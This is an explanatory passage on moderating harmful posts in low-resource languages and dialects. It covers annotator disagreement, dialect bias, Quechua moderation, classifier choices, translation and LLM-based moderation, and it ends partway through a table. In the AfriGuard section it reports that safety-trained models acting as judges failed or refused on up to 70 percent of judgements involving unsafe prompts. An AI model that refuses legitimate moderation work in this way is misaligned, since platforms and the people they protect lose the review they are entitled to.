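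The AfriHate team couldn't find enough speakers of African languages on the usual crowdsourcing sites, so it trained its own annotators and appointed a native speaker to check quality in each language. Elswah and colleagues heard from Swahili researchers who relied on students or AI tools to label posts. They also report that a shortage of annotators who speak Maghrebi dialects made labels inconsistent. One industry employee told Shahid and colleagues that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

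Annotators who speak the language can still be biased. Shahid and colleagues cite research on the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which found that moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced how their teams labelled ethnic hate speech, while moderators from minorities had little say. In a conflict like that, a team needs annotators from several groups and a way to stop the largest group from always outvoting the others.

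### When annotators disagree

Researchers usually measure disagreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance. AfriHate used this version:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who agree, and k is the number of labels. With three labels, annotators who chose at random would agree a third of the time, which gives a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. AfriHate's scores ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. If k is 3, pairs of annotators agreed about 64 percent of the time at the lowest score and 87 percent at the highest. The highest scores are partly due to how the tweets were selected. Native speakers had already picked out likely abuse in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu, and the clearest cases are easier to agree on.

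AfriHate then gave each tweet the label that most annotators chose. This is simple, but it treats a tweet that two out of three annotators considered hateful the same as one that all three did. A classifier that agrees with the dissenting annotator is also marked wrong. Muhammad and colleagues published the individual labels too, so other researchers can study the disagreements.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the majority vote with two alternatives. With soft labels, the model learns from the proportion of annotators who chose each label, so a comment that two of three annotators called sexist counts as two-thirds sexist. In the perspectivist approach, the model predicts each annotator's answer separately. For the models they trained on their data, soft labels produced predictions closer to the annotators' views on disputed comments, but further from them on comments where everyone agreed.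 Neither alternative reliably predicted which comments people would dispute, so a platform couldn't use them to decide which posts need a second opinion.

Majority labels also hid a large difference between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had a similar overall score to smaller Arabic models trained on the labelled comments. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist, including religious advice on modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. Giving it the annotators' definition of sexism reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The smaller models missed sexism that was implied or phrased as advice. A platform that looked only at the scores might not notice that using GPT-5.6 Terra would remove ordinary discussion, while using the smaller models would leave sexist comments up.

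If a developer translates English posts and keeps the original labels, the dataset contains no judgments from native speakers of the target language, so their disagreement can't be measured. The labels may look consistent even if native speakers would dispute half of them.

### How labels penalise a dialect

Suppose annotators wrongly mark 5 of every 100 harmless posts in a standard language as offensive, but 15 of every 100 in a dialect they don't know well. A model trained on their labels can match them better if it treats the dialect's ordinary grammar and vocabulary as weak evidence of offence. It will then give higher offensiveness scores to new harmless posts in the dialect. Testing the model on posts that the same annotators labelled won't reveal the problem, because the test counts their mistakes as correct answers.

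The classic evidence concerns African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Sabadin and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. In the first, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call these tweets offensive when told which dialect they were probably in. In the second, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

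More recent measurements suggest the problem persists. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model for detecting toxic text. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Such ratios can be large even when both averages are tiny. The number of harmless posts a platform would wrongly remove depends on the score it sets as the threshold for removal.

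Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found a related bias in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. The reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences when the text was in African American English, and they often scored mainstream English higher. Reward models don't moderate posts, but like moderation systems they learn from human judgements, and a chatbot trained with a biased reward model may show the same bias in whatever a company uses it for.

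Keleg and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which linked wrongful moderation of dialectal Arabic to sending content to reviewers who speak a different dialect. Even when Bazaid and Zubiaga matched every comment to annotators who were native speakers of its dialect, models still did worse on Egyptian Arabic. Neither the share of disputed comments nor how dialectal the comments were fully explained the gap.

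### Is the problem only a shortage of data?

Shahid and colleagues argue that scarce data is only part of the reason moderation fails in low-resource languages. Their interviewees, most of them native speakers of one of the languages studied, also blamed restricted access to posts, low investment and methods designed around English. The researchers trace these problems to colonial rule, which suppressed many of the languages and left less written text in them.

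A lack of money and access helps explain why data is scarce. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team prioritized the United States because most of the revenue came from Western markets. Small companies and vendors said that large platforms wanted their tools and datasets, but only for free. Swahili researchers couldn't buy the processors they needed in Kenya or Tanzania and relied on contacts in the United States. With more money and open access, these researchers could produce much more data.

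More data wouldn't necessarily resolve the complaint about English-centred design. One example is the tokenisers described earlier, which split Quechua words in the wrong places, and another is spelling correction. In Tamil, *ama* means "yes" and *amma* means "mother", but people on social media stretch either word to *aammaa*. Software that restores standard spellings can choose the wrong word, and because *aammaa* also appears in gendered insults, the classifier may miss the abuse.

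AfriHate offers a rough test of the argument because it covers fifteen languages with the same three labels. The table shows results for seven of them. Each F1 score comes from AfroXLMR-76L, a model already trained on text in African languages, after further training on labelled tweets in that language alone.

| Language | Training tweets | Annotator agreement (kappa) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
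| Swahili | 14,760 | 0.55 | 91.7 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 7,416 | 0.65 | 68.4 |
| Amharic | 3,467 | 0.63 | 74.4 |
| Igbo | 3,419 | 0.80 | 89.6 |
| Yoruba | 3,336 | 0.68 | 72.4 |
| isiXhosa | 2,502 | 0.62 | 84.4 |
| Algerian Arabic | 716 | 0.68 | 53.5 |

The largest dataset has the highest score and the smallest has the lowest, but size and score are only weakly related among the rest. Nigerian Pidgin has the second-largest training set of all fifteen languages and the second-lowest score. Eight languages have between 3,174 and 3,547 training tweets, yet their scores range from 71.1 to 89.6. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the smallest dataset is Algerian or Moroccan Arabic. If it is Moroccan, which scored 80.1, size explains even less of the variation. Annotator agreement doesn't explain the pattern either, since Swahili has the best score despite a low kappa.

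This test is limited because the tweets in some languages were probably easier to classify than those in others. The model had also been trained beforehand on different amounts of ordinary text in each language, which is itself a kind of data scarcity.

More data did help in places. When Muhammad and colleagues trained one model on all fifteen languages together, the Algerian score rose from 53.5 to 63.3. But a dataset of reasonable size can still contain too few hateful examples. The Yoruba dataset has 4,879 tweets, but only 150 are hateful, and in one test the Yoruba model's F1 score for hate was 6.9. GPT-4o scored 53.0 with 20 examples in its prompt, although it did worse than the trained models in most of the other languages.

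The strongest support for Shahid and colleagues comes from English. It has more data than any other language, yet models still penalise African American English. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the problem lies partly in what models learn from the data. The 2019 experiment supports this conclusion, because annotators changed their labels once they knew the dialect. If a platform bought ten times as many Swahili labels from annotators who didn't know the dialects, its classifier would probably make the same mistakes more consistently.

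### Quechua

Quechua is a family of Indigenous languages with about ten million speakers, mostly in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador. Some varieties differ greatly. Quechua is mainly spoken rather than written, and its written form has few fixed rules, so users spell the same word in different ways even within a dialect. A classifier that has learned one spelling of an insult may miss the others. Many speakers also switch between Quechua and Spanish.

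Quechua researchers told Shahid and colleagues that technology companies rely on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which have little in common with TikTok comments. A lecturer in Peru said that a new Quechua dataset is often the first of its kind. Researchers can't hurry the volunteers who label it, and even part of a dataset takes months. A Quechua linguist wanted companies to build datasets with Indigenous speakers instead of relying on machine translation. When the linguist's group contacted Google, the company suggested they work as volunteers.

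Thakur (2026), in *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, interviewed 15 people, including Quechua creators and moderators. The moderators worked with policies that companies had written in English, translated into Spanish and then tried to adapt to Quechua. Often there was no equivalent word, and the moderators had to explain in a report why a Quechua expression broke the same rule as a Spanish one. One moderator said that companies looked for single hateful words, but that hate in Indigenous languages is "always a phrase or a concept". For instance, one commenter told a woman that she spoke nonsense "with a dog's mouth", meaning that nobody should believe her. Banning the word "dog" would catch that comment, but also every harmless post that mentions a dog.

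A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Only a few years earlier, another major company had hired its first moderators who spoke Indigenous languages. Language specialists were surprised to hear that automated systems were used for Quechua, because they didn't think the technology was ready.

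Some users told Elswah and colleagues that they posted in Quechua when platforms would probably remove the same content in Spanish, because Quechua often went unmoderated. People who abuse Quechua speakers also benefit from this gap. A woman who makes Quechua videos told Thakur that platforms restricted certain words in Spanish and English, but not in Quechua. Another creator had to set up her own filters to hide sexual comments.

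In a survey of 161 Quechua speakers, 42 percent nevertheless said that platforms had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 41 percent of Maghrebi Arabic speakers and 22 percent of Swahili speakers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, because many respondents also post in Spanish and the figure doesn't separate the two languages. The survey also used a convenience sample in which about 85 percent had a university degree, so it is weak evidence about Quechua speakers in general.

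A lack of labelled Quechua data limited Thakur's attempt to measure abuse. He collected 28,625 comments on videos by six Quechua women with large followings on TikTok and YouTube. Without a suitable Quechua training set, he trained a multilingual model on English and Spanish posts about gender-based abuse. It flagged 15.3 percent of the comments. However, 8,746 comments (30.5 percent) were entirely or mostly in Quechua, and Thakur didn't trust the model to classify them. When he excluded those and kept only flags with a probability of at least 70 percent, the flagged share fell to 5.9 percent.

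Even that lower figure is uncertain. The model labelled most of the flagged comments as misogynistic threats, but many of them only asked a woman where she lived. That question can be frightening from a stranger, though it is far from an explicit threat. The dataset also excludes anything the platforms had already removed. There is no reliable figure for the comments in Quechua, although Thakur found violent and sexual examples when he looked through them.

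Quechua has far more speakers than most Indigenous languages, so smaller ones may face worse shortages. Thakur's interviewees said that moderation firms also hired too few speakers of other Indigenous languages. Having many speakers doesn't guarantee good tools either. Santali, an Indigenous language of eastern India and neighbouring countries, has millions of speakers, yet it needed the most tokens of the four Indian languages compared earlier.

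### Consent and community control

People who post on social media rarely agree to have their posts used as training data. Muhammad and colleagues replaced the usernames in the tweets they collected, but in a small language community, readers may still recognise a person from a story or a turn of phrase. Thakur left out the names of accounts and commenters and didn't print full comments in the original language. People can choose whether to donate their messages, but a WhatsApp chat also contains other people's words. Shahid and colleagues point to a donation tool designed to protect donors and their contacts.

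They also recommend that anyone who wants Indigenous people to label harmful posts should explain the task beforehand, let them refuse, support their wellbeing and pay them. Karya, a non-profit data company in India, pays disadvantaged workers nearly 20 times the local minimum wage. Shahid and colleagues argue that communities whose languages have little presence online should have a say in how researchers collect and use the data, and they cite guidelines from the Indigenous Protocol and AI working group. African researchers have joined networks such as Masakhane partly to regain ownership of data from their own communities.

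Muhammad and colleagues published AfriHate for anyone to use, which lets poorly funded researchers build on it. They state that nobody should use models trained on it to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. But once the files are public, it is hard to stop a company from ignoring those conditions or using the annotators' work without paying for it. A community that keeps its data private can negotiate conditions of use and payment, but may have to wait longer for a classifier that recognises abuse in its language.

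Some speakers may not want platforms to get better at processing their language. A good Quechua classifier would help the women in Thakur's study, but it would also make other users feel less able to speak freely. If a company trained the classifier on rules translated from Spanish, users could lose that freedom without gaining much protection from abuse.

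## Choosing a classifier for a language

Once a platform knows what language a post is in, it needs software to judge the text. It has five main options: a keyword list, a classifier trained for that language, a multilingual classifier, translation into English before classification, and a large language model that receives the platform's policy along with the post. A platform can also combine them, for example by running a classifier that needs little computing power on every post and a language model on the posts it can't classify with confidence.

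These options can produce different results for the same comment. One YouTube comment in romanised Tamil reads "Hey nee 9 taane", or roughly "Hey, you're a 9, aren't you?" In Tamil, "9" is also slang for a transgender person, and annotators labelled the comment transphobic. When Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) had GPT-3.5 translate it into English for *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, it became a compliment, "you are a 9 out of 10".

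### Keyword lists

A keyword list flags or blocks every post that contains a listed word. It needs no training data and very little computing power, and a moderator can see which word caused a flag. The main cost is paying speakers to update the list as insults change, as Swahili insults did between Kenya's 2007–08 and 2022 elections.

No word list can handle the Tamil comment well. If the platform adds "9", it flags prices, cricket scores and birthdays, but if it leaves "9" out, the insult stays up. Over-flagging is easy to notice because the review queue fills with harmless posts that contain the same listed word. Missed abuse is much harder to notice because a post without a listed word never reaches the queue unless a user reports it.

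Trained classifiers can also react to single words. Functional tests check for this with short sentences that share vocabulary but differ in meaning. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,579 such test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, all validated by native speakers. One harmless Tagalog sentence means "We have respect for Muslims", while an Indonesian one threatens to keep attacking Muslims until they leave. A classifier that has only learned to associate the word "Muslim" with hate will flag both. The models in the study did worst on slang, and they also struggled with implied hate and with counter-speech (posts that quote or answer hate to oppose it). Accuracy was lowest in Tagalog.

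### A classifier trained for one language

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned general patterns from ordinary text, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled posts. If enough of those posts use "9" as an insult, the classifier can learn that *nee 9* ("you 9") is suspicious and "9 rupees" isn't.

Fine-tuning a small model is cheap, so most of the money goes on labelling. The AfriHate training sets described earlier ranged from about 700 to nearly 15,000 tweets per language. A platform that covers 70 languages and trains a separate classifier for each of ten rules in each language needs 700 classifiers, all of which need new examples as slang changes.

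A classifier of this kind fails on anything missing from its training posts, such as another dialect, a new insult or a different subject. The problem may not show up in its test scores, because developers often take the test posts from the same collection as the training posts. A platform can check for it by having speakers label a sample of recent posts from the live service. If the classifier does much worse on these than on the original test posts, it has probably learned the peculiarities of one collection.

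### How cross-lingual transfer works

A company can train a multilingual classifier on labeled posts that are mostly in English, then use it on posts in dozens of other languages.

1. Developers train one model on ordinary text in many languages, often by hiding words and having the model predict them. Two widely used models of this type, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, each cover about 100 languages. All the languages share the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they have some tokens in common, such as names, digits and borrowed words.
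2. The model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Texts that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. A Tamil threat and its English equivalent may therefore end up close together, even if the model never had the two side by side in training.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on labelled English posts. In the simplest version, the classifier calculates

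   score = σ(w·h + b)

The classifier scores a post as σ(w·h + b), where h is the post's vector, w is a list of weights that sets how much each number in h counts towards harm, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful English posts score high and harmless ones score low. The platform then uses the same model, w and b to score a Tamil post. If the vector of a Tamil threat is close to that of an English threat, the two get similar scores, and the classifier works without any labelled Tamil posts.

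English assumptions can enter through the vector or the weights. If "you're a 9" appeared mostly in English in the model's training text, the model may place the Tamil comment near compliments about someone's looks. Training on English labels adjusts the weights only for distinctions that affect those labels, and no English post's label depends on whether "9" is a number or a Tamil insult. So even if the vector captures the insult, the score may not reflect it. Training on more unlabelled Tamil text can improve the vectors, but correcting the weights requires labelled Tamil examples. The Basque word for dove, mentioned earlier, could cause both errors.

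*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely several embedding models match English sentences with their Tamil translations. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.351 for Cohere's embed-v4.0 and 0.739 for a model from Snowflake. The researchers then trained the same small classifier on each model's vectors, using mostly English and Singlish, Singapore's mixed variety of English. On Tamil text, the classifier had an F1 score of 3.8 with the Cohere vectors and 41.7 with the Snowflake ones, so poor alignment can ruin transfer between languages. But close alignment doesn't guarantee that transfer works, since the best score, 66.6, came from an OpenAI model that matched Tamil and English less closely than some of its rivals.

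A multilingual classifier returns a score for any text, even in a language it has barely learned, so failures to transfer from one language to another are easy to overlook. A simple check is to score the same insult in two languages. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Google's toxicity scorer gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A platform with a threshold between those scores would act on the English insult but not the Hindi one.

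### Translating into English first

The platform can instead translate each post and run its English classifier on the translation. This requires no labelled posts in the original language and lets reviewers who read only English check the decision. However, the platform has to pay for and wait for each translation.

A wrong translation can still be fluent. A reviewer who reads "you are a 9 out of 10" has no reason to suspect that the original was an insult, so someone who knows Tamil has to compare the two versions to find the error.

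Chan and colleagues tested the method on hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people, with datasets in English, Italian, Chinese and a mix of English and Tamil. GPT-3.5 first classified each post in its original language, with no training examples. It then translated the non-English posts and classified the translations. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on each version and tested it again. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 and, for comparison, the score a classifier would get by flagging every post, which follows from the share of hateful posts in each dataset.

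| Language | Hateful posts | Flagging everything | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, translated | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.6% | 65.4 | 79.5 | – | 86.9 | – |
| Chinese | 38.0% | 55.1 | 74.6 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| Italian | 40.2% | 57.3 | 59.9 | 53.6 | 83.8 | 74.2 |
| English-Tamil | 10.8% | 19.4 | 36.2 | 32.0 | 53.9 | 40.4 |

Translation lowered every overall score. In Italian, GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning barely beat a classifier that flags everything, and after translation it did worse than that classifier. One translation error turned an Italian slur for gay men into "rich man". For English-Tamil, translation cut recall from 49.8 to 29.4 percent and raised precision from 28.4 to 35.1 percent, as one would expect if it removed many of the insults.

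The English-Tamil scores are low partly because few of those posts are hateful, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. The raw gap between English and English-Tamil therefore overstates the effect of code-switching. Still, fine-tuning on the original mixed posts worked much better than fine-tuning on translations.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old and translation has improved a lot since, but newer models still label some posts differently after translation. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label about 4,400 Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, translate them into English and then label the translations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed between 15.9 and 18.0 percent of their labels. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed 27.3 and 31.6 percent. Each model labeled between 2.4 and 9.9 percent of posts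 as normal in Urdu but harmful in English.

When a label changes after translation, at least one of the two labels must be wrong, but the change doesn't show which. Translation quality also matters. On a sample of 125 posts, the three larger models changed 12.0 to 15.2 percent of their labels with Google Translate and 19.2 to 24.8 percent with NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. Labels changed least often for romanised Urdu and for posts mixing Urdu and English. The researchers suggest that this is because such text shares more tokens with English, but they had only one dataset of each kind. Labels that don't change may still be wrong, since a model can misjudge both versions of a post.

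Translating text into English before classifying it sometimes helps. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite a 2024 study of three low-resource South Asian languages in which language models classified English translations more accurately than the originals. Translation seems most likely to help when the abuse is plain and the translation software handles the language better than the classifier does. It is less promising for humour and sarcasm. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), which tests multilingual models on mixed Hindi and English, leaves both out because earlier research found that translations often lose them.

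### Giving a language model the policy

A large language model can take the platform's rule and a post in one prompt and return a label, sometimes with a reason. The platform can change the rule by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. For example, a Tamil-speaking policy team could add a line explaining what "9" can mean, and it would take effect at once. Guard models work similarly but are usually smaller and often have fixed categories of harm.

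Neither type needs labelled examples for training, though the platform still needs some for testing. The main expense is running a large model on every post. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tried five prompts on each open model but only one on the paid models, to save money.

These models also carry English assumptions. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that language models learn many languages from general text, but developers do most of the later safety training in English. A model may therefore process Hausa well but still classify harm using patterns it learned from English examples. Mustafa and Wu also found that only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focus mainly on low-resource languages, so developers have few ways to notice the problem.

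AfriGuard, one of the newest tests, covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with about 1,000 prompts in each. The researchers had a language model write safe and unsafe requests about the same local situation, translated them with Google's software, and paid native speakers to label them and correct the translations. They compared general models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6, with guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

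The general models did much better than the guard models. Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1 or lower at telling safe from unsafe prompts, and guessing would score about 50 because the two kinds are equally common. Llama Guard mostly missed harmful prompts, while many of the others flagged too many harmless ones. The leading commercial models kept most of their English performance in the African languages and made far fewer errors of both kinds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, scoring about 15 points lower than in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6.

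Assigning each prompt to one of ten categories of harm was much harder. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 averaged 54 in the African languages, and no dedicated guard model averaged more than 33. Language explains only part of this, because the task was also difficult for the models in English. A wrong category can lead a platform to apply the wrong rule and therefore the wrong penalty.

Azime and colleagues also scored how safely models replied to the prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna got 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 32.2 and 76.0. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the scores and might be biased towards Luna, since both are OpenAI models, but human reviewers agreed with at least 87 percent of the Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba verdicts they checked.

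A safety-trained model can also refuse to moderate. When the researchers tested different models as judges, up to 70 percent of judgements involving unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. A platform that treated a missing answer as "no violation" would leave up some of the worst posts, so it needs to count these failures and send the posts to human reviewers.

The AfriGuard prompts are tidier than social media posts. They are requests to a chatbot, half of them are harmful, and the purpose of the harmful ones is usually clear. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used real tweets. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, in representative samples of eight major languages. GPT-5.1, given no examples, found a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low.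 No other classifier combined high precision with high recall at any threshold. Results were particularly poor for non-European languages.

One reason is that hate speech is rare. About 29 in every 10,000 of the tweets were hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, which would be a respectable result on most benchmarks. Out of 10,000 tweets, it would flag about 23 hateful ones and 997 others, a precision of about 2 percent. Many of the highest-scoring false positives in the study were rude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group.

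GPT-5.1 also gave each tweet only a label, while the other classifiers gave scores. Half of the hateful tweets were among the top 3.2 percent by score, so a classifier too inaccurate to remove posts by itself could still help reviewers decide what to read first.

The best general models have thus closed most of the gap with English for explicit requests in large African languages. Their errors on the tweets, the Urdu posts and the YouTube comments in the Arabic sexism study show that they have made less progress with ordinary posts. Performance also varies between low-resource languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which tested somewhat older models on general language tasks, found that models sorted Swahili texts by topic almost as well as English ones, while results for Wolof were among the weakest. None of these tests includes the newest models, which may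 do better.

### When a small local model wins

Two experiments on mixed-language text seem to conflict on whether small models are good enough. The first is in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty, 2025), which introduces IndoHateMix, a dataset of 11,725 posts from the Indian platform Koo. Many of the posts mix Hindi and English or use romanised Hindi. Three annotators marked 38 percent of the posts as hateful. The researchers fine-tuned mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and several language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on most of the posts and tested them on the rest. They also tested Perspective API and GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning.

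| Model | Fine-tuned on IndoHateMix? | Posts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 76% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Yes | 74% |
| mBERT | Yes | 73% |
| Perspective API | No | 70% |

A classifier that labelled every post harmless would be correct 62 percent of the time, so the smaller models added little. Llama-3.1-8B trained on a tenth of the data still beat mBERT trained on all of it. Llama also handled indirect insults, sarcasm and long political posts better. Singh and colleagues conclude that collecting varied local data for large models may make more sense than continuing to build specialised small ones.

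The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is less informative because its prompt asked it to choose between "Hate" and "Non-Hate" without defining them. The annotators used a broad definition of hate, which covered a post criticising party leaders with the line "a clever enemy is much better than a stupid friend". Some of Llama's advantage probably came from learning this definition, and a clearer prompt might have narrowed the difference.

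In the second experiment, the small model performed better. Tan and colleagues, who include staff of Singapore's government technology agency, built LionGuard 2 to moderate Singlish, which combines English with words from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a tiny classifier with 0.85 million parameters scores the vector for six kinds of harm. The training set has only 26,207 texts, more than three-quarters of them comments from Singaporean forums. To reduce human annotation, the team checked which language models agreed best with six people, then had three models label the texts and discarded any text on which the three disagreed.

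The table gives F1 scores on RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test, for LionGuard 2 and several general-purpose moderation tools.

| System | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6 | 73.0 |

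The Singlish margin is large, but LionGuard 2 and the RabakBench test share some creators and use the same categories of harm. Both facts probably favour LionGuard 2.

The source of the training data mattered more than the size of the model. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for one trained only on public English datasets. Training on both raised the average only to 81.5. In an early trial on Singlish, the team also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. It scored 89.8 after 16 hours of training on a specialised processor, while the small classifier scored 85.8 after a minute on an ordinary one.

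LionGuard 2 scored lower than two larger systems in Tamil, for which the team had almost no local data. Machine translation didn't make up for the shortage. A classifier trained on Singlish comments and their Malay and Tamil translations scored 23.1 in Tamil, compared with 50.9 for one trained on the Singlish comments alone. The researchers suspect that the translations often failed to preserve the abuse, as happened with the "9" comment.

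These results conflict less than they first appear to. In both studies, a model trained on local data beat general tools that were not. When models had the same local training data, the larger one did clearly better on Hindi-English political posts but only slightly better on Singlish. LionGuard 2 also depends on OpenAI's much larger embedding model, so it is not as small as it looks.

A small local model makes most sense when a platform has thousands of representative labelled posts, the rules are stable and the volume is high enough to make a large model expensive. In *Small Wins Big* (2026), a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact older model, detected sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English more accurately than the study's large language models, which had only a prompt or a few examples. If local labels are scarce or the rules change often, a large general model is usually the better choice.

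Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters that was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times as large. But ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1 at separating safe from unsafe prompts in the African languages, so matching it wouldn't make a classifier good enough to remove posts automatically.

### What the closure of Perspective API removes

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores text for toxicity, threats, insults and similar qualities. It launched in 2017 and supports 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw says that there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and that the company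 won't help users move to another service.

When Perspective closes, small publishers and researchers will lose a classifier they could use without paying for servers, labels or each request. It was also among the better options in several of the languages it supported. Tonneau and colleagues found that it was the best of the conventional classifiers they tested on tweets, though it was far too inaccurate to moderate hate speech on its own. The closure changes little for speakers of the many languages Perspective never supported, such as Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers.

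Researchers will also lose a shared way to measure toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Some compared new classifiers with it, some used it to measure abuse in online discussions, and others used it to filter training data for language models or score their output. Once the service closes, nobody can run it on new posts to see whether toxicity has risen since an earlier study, or repeat earlier measurements to check them.

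Those measurements were already hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. The tool's errors also spread to other systems. Because it shared the bias against African American English described earlier, developers who used it to filter training data removed too much of that dialect and couldn't detect the loss with the same tool.

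Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not on texts written since.

The replacements also have limits. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages and was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it is built on some of the same assumptions as Perspective. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it scored 7.4 on Tamil in the Singapore test, and the company can change the underlying model without notice. LionGuard 2 has a similar weakness, since its developers would have to retrain it if OpenAI changed the embedding model. Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use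 models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, which researchers can keep running even if the developer stops maintaining them.

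## Setting thresholds and staffing human review

A platform has to decide how to act on a classifier's scores and how many people to employ to review the posts that software can't settle. These choices depend on each other, because sending more posts to review helps only if someone who can read them has time to do so.

### Routing posts with two thresholds

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) models a simple version of this system. The software allows posts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold as hateful, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

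Moving the thresholds further apart reduces automatic mistakes but lengthens the review queue. The researchers decided that the system could allow at most 5 percent of hateful posts and flag at most 10 percent of harmless ones. They then tried many pairs of thresholds on 738 English posts and kept the pair that met both limits with the fewest reviews. The lower threshold was 0.031 and the upper one was 0.80, so the system allows a post only when the model scores it as almost certainly harmless. It would automatically flag the cricket fan's post, which has an invented score of 0.83.

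The researchers tested no upper threshold below 0.80. At 0.80, the system flagged only 7.3 percent of harmless English posts, well under the limit, so a slightly lower threshold might have met both limits with fewer reviews.

### Why thresholds tuned on English misfire

A threshold works the same way in two languages only if the scores mean the same thing in both. Calibration is how closely a model's scores match the true frequency of harm. If the model is well calibrated in English, about 80 of every 100 English posts that score 0.80 are harmful. Suppose only 50 of every 100 Tamil-English posts with that score are harmful. A platform that flags posts at 0.80 would then be wrong about 50 of every 100 Tamil-English posts with that score, compared with about 20 in English, even though it applies the same rule to both.

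Scores can also be too low, so real threats fall below the lower threshold and nobody reviews them. Or the model may score most posts between the two thresholds, which produces few automatic mistakes but a very long review queue.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested this with 3,017 English posts, each with a Tamil-English and a Tamil version. They fine-tuned mBERT, the multilingual model described earlier, on English posts only and kept the English thresholds for all three versions. The table converts their results to counts per 10,000. The rows have different denominators, so the numbers in a column can't be added.

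| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review, per 10,000 posts | 1,380 | 2,970 | 6,370 |
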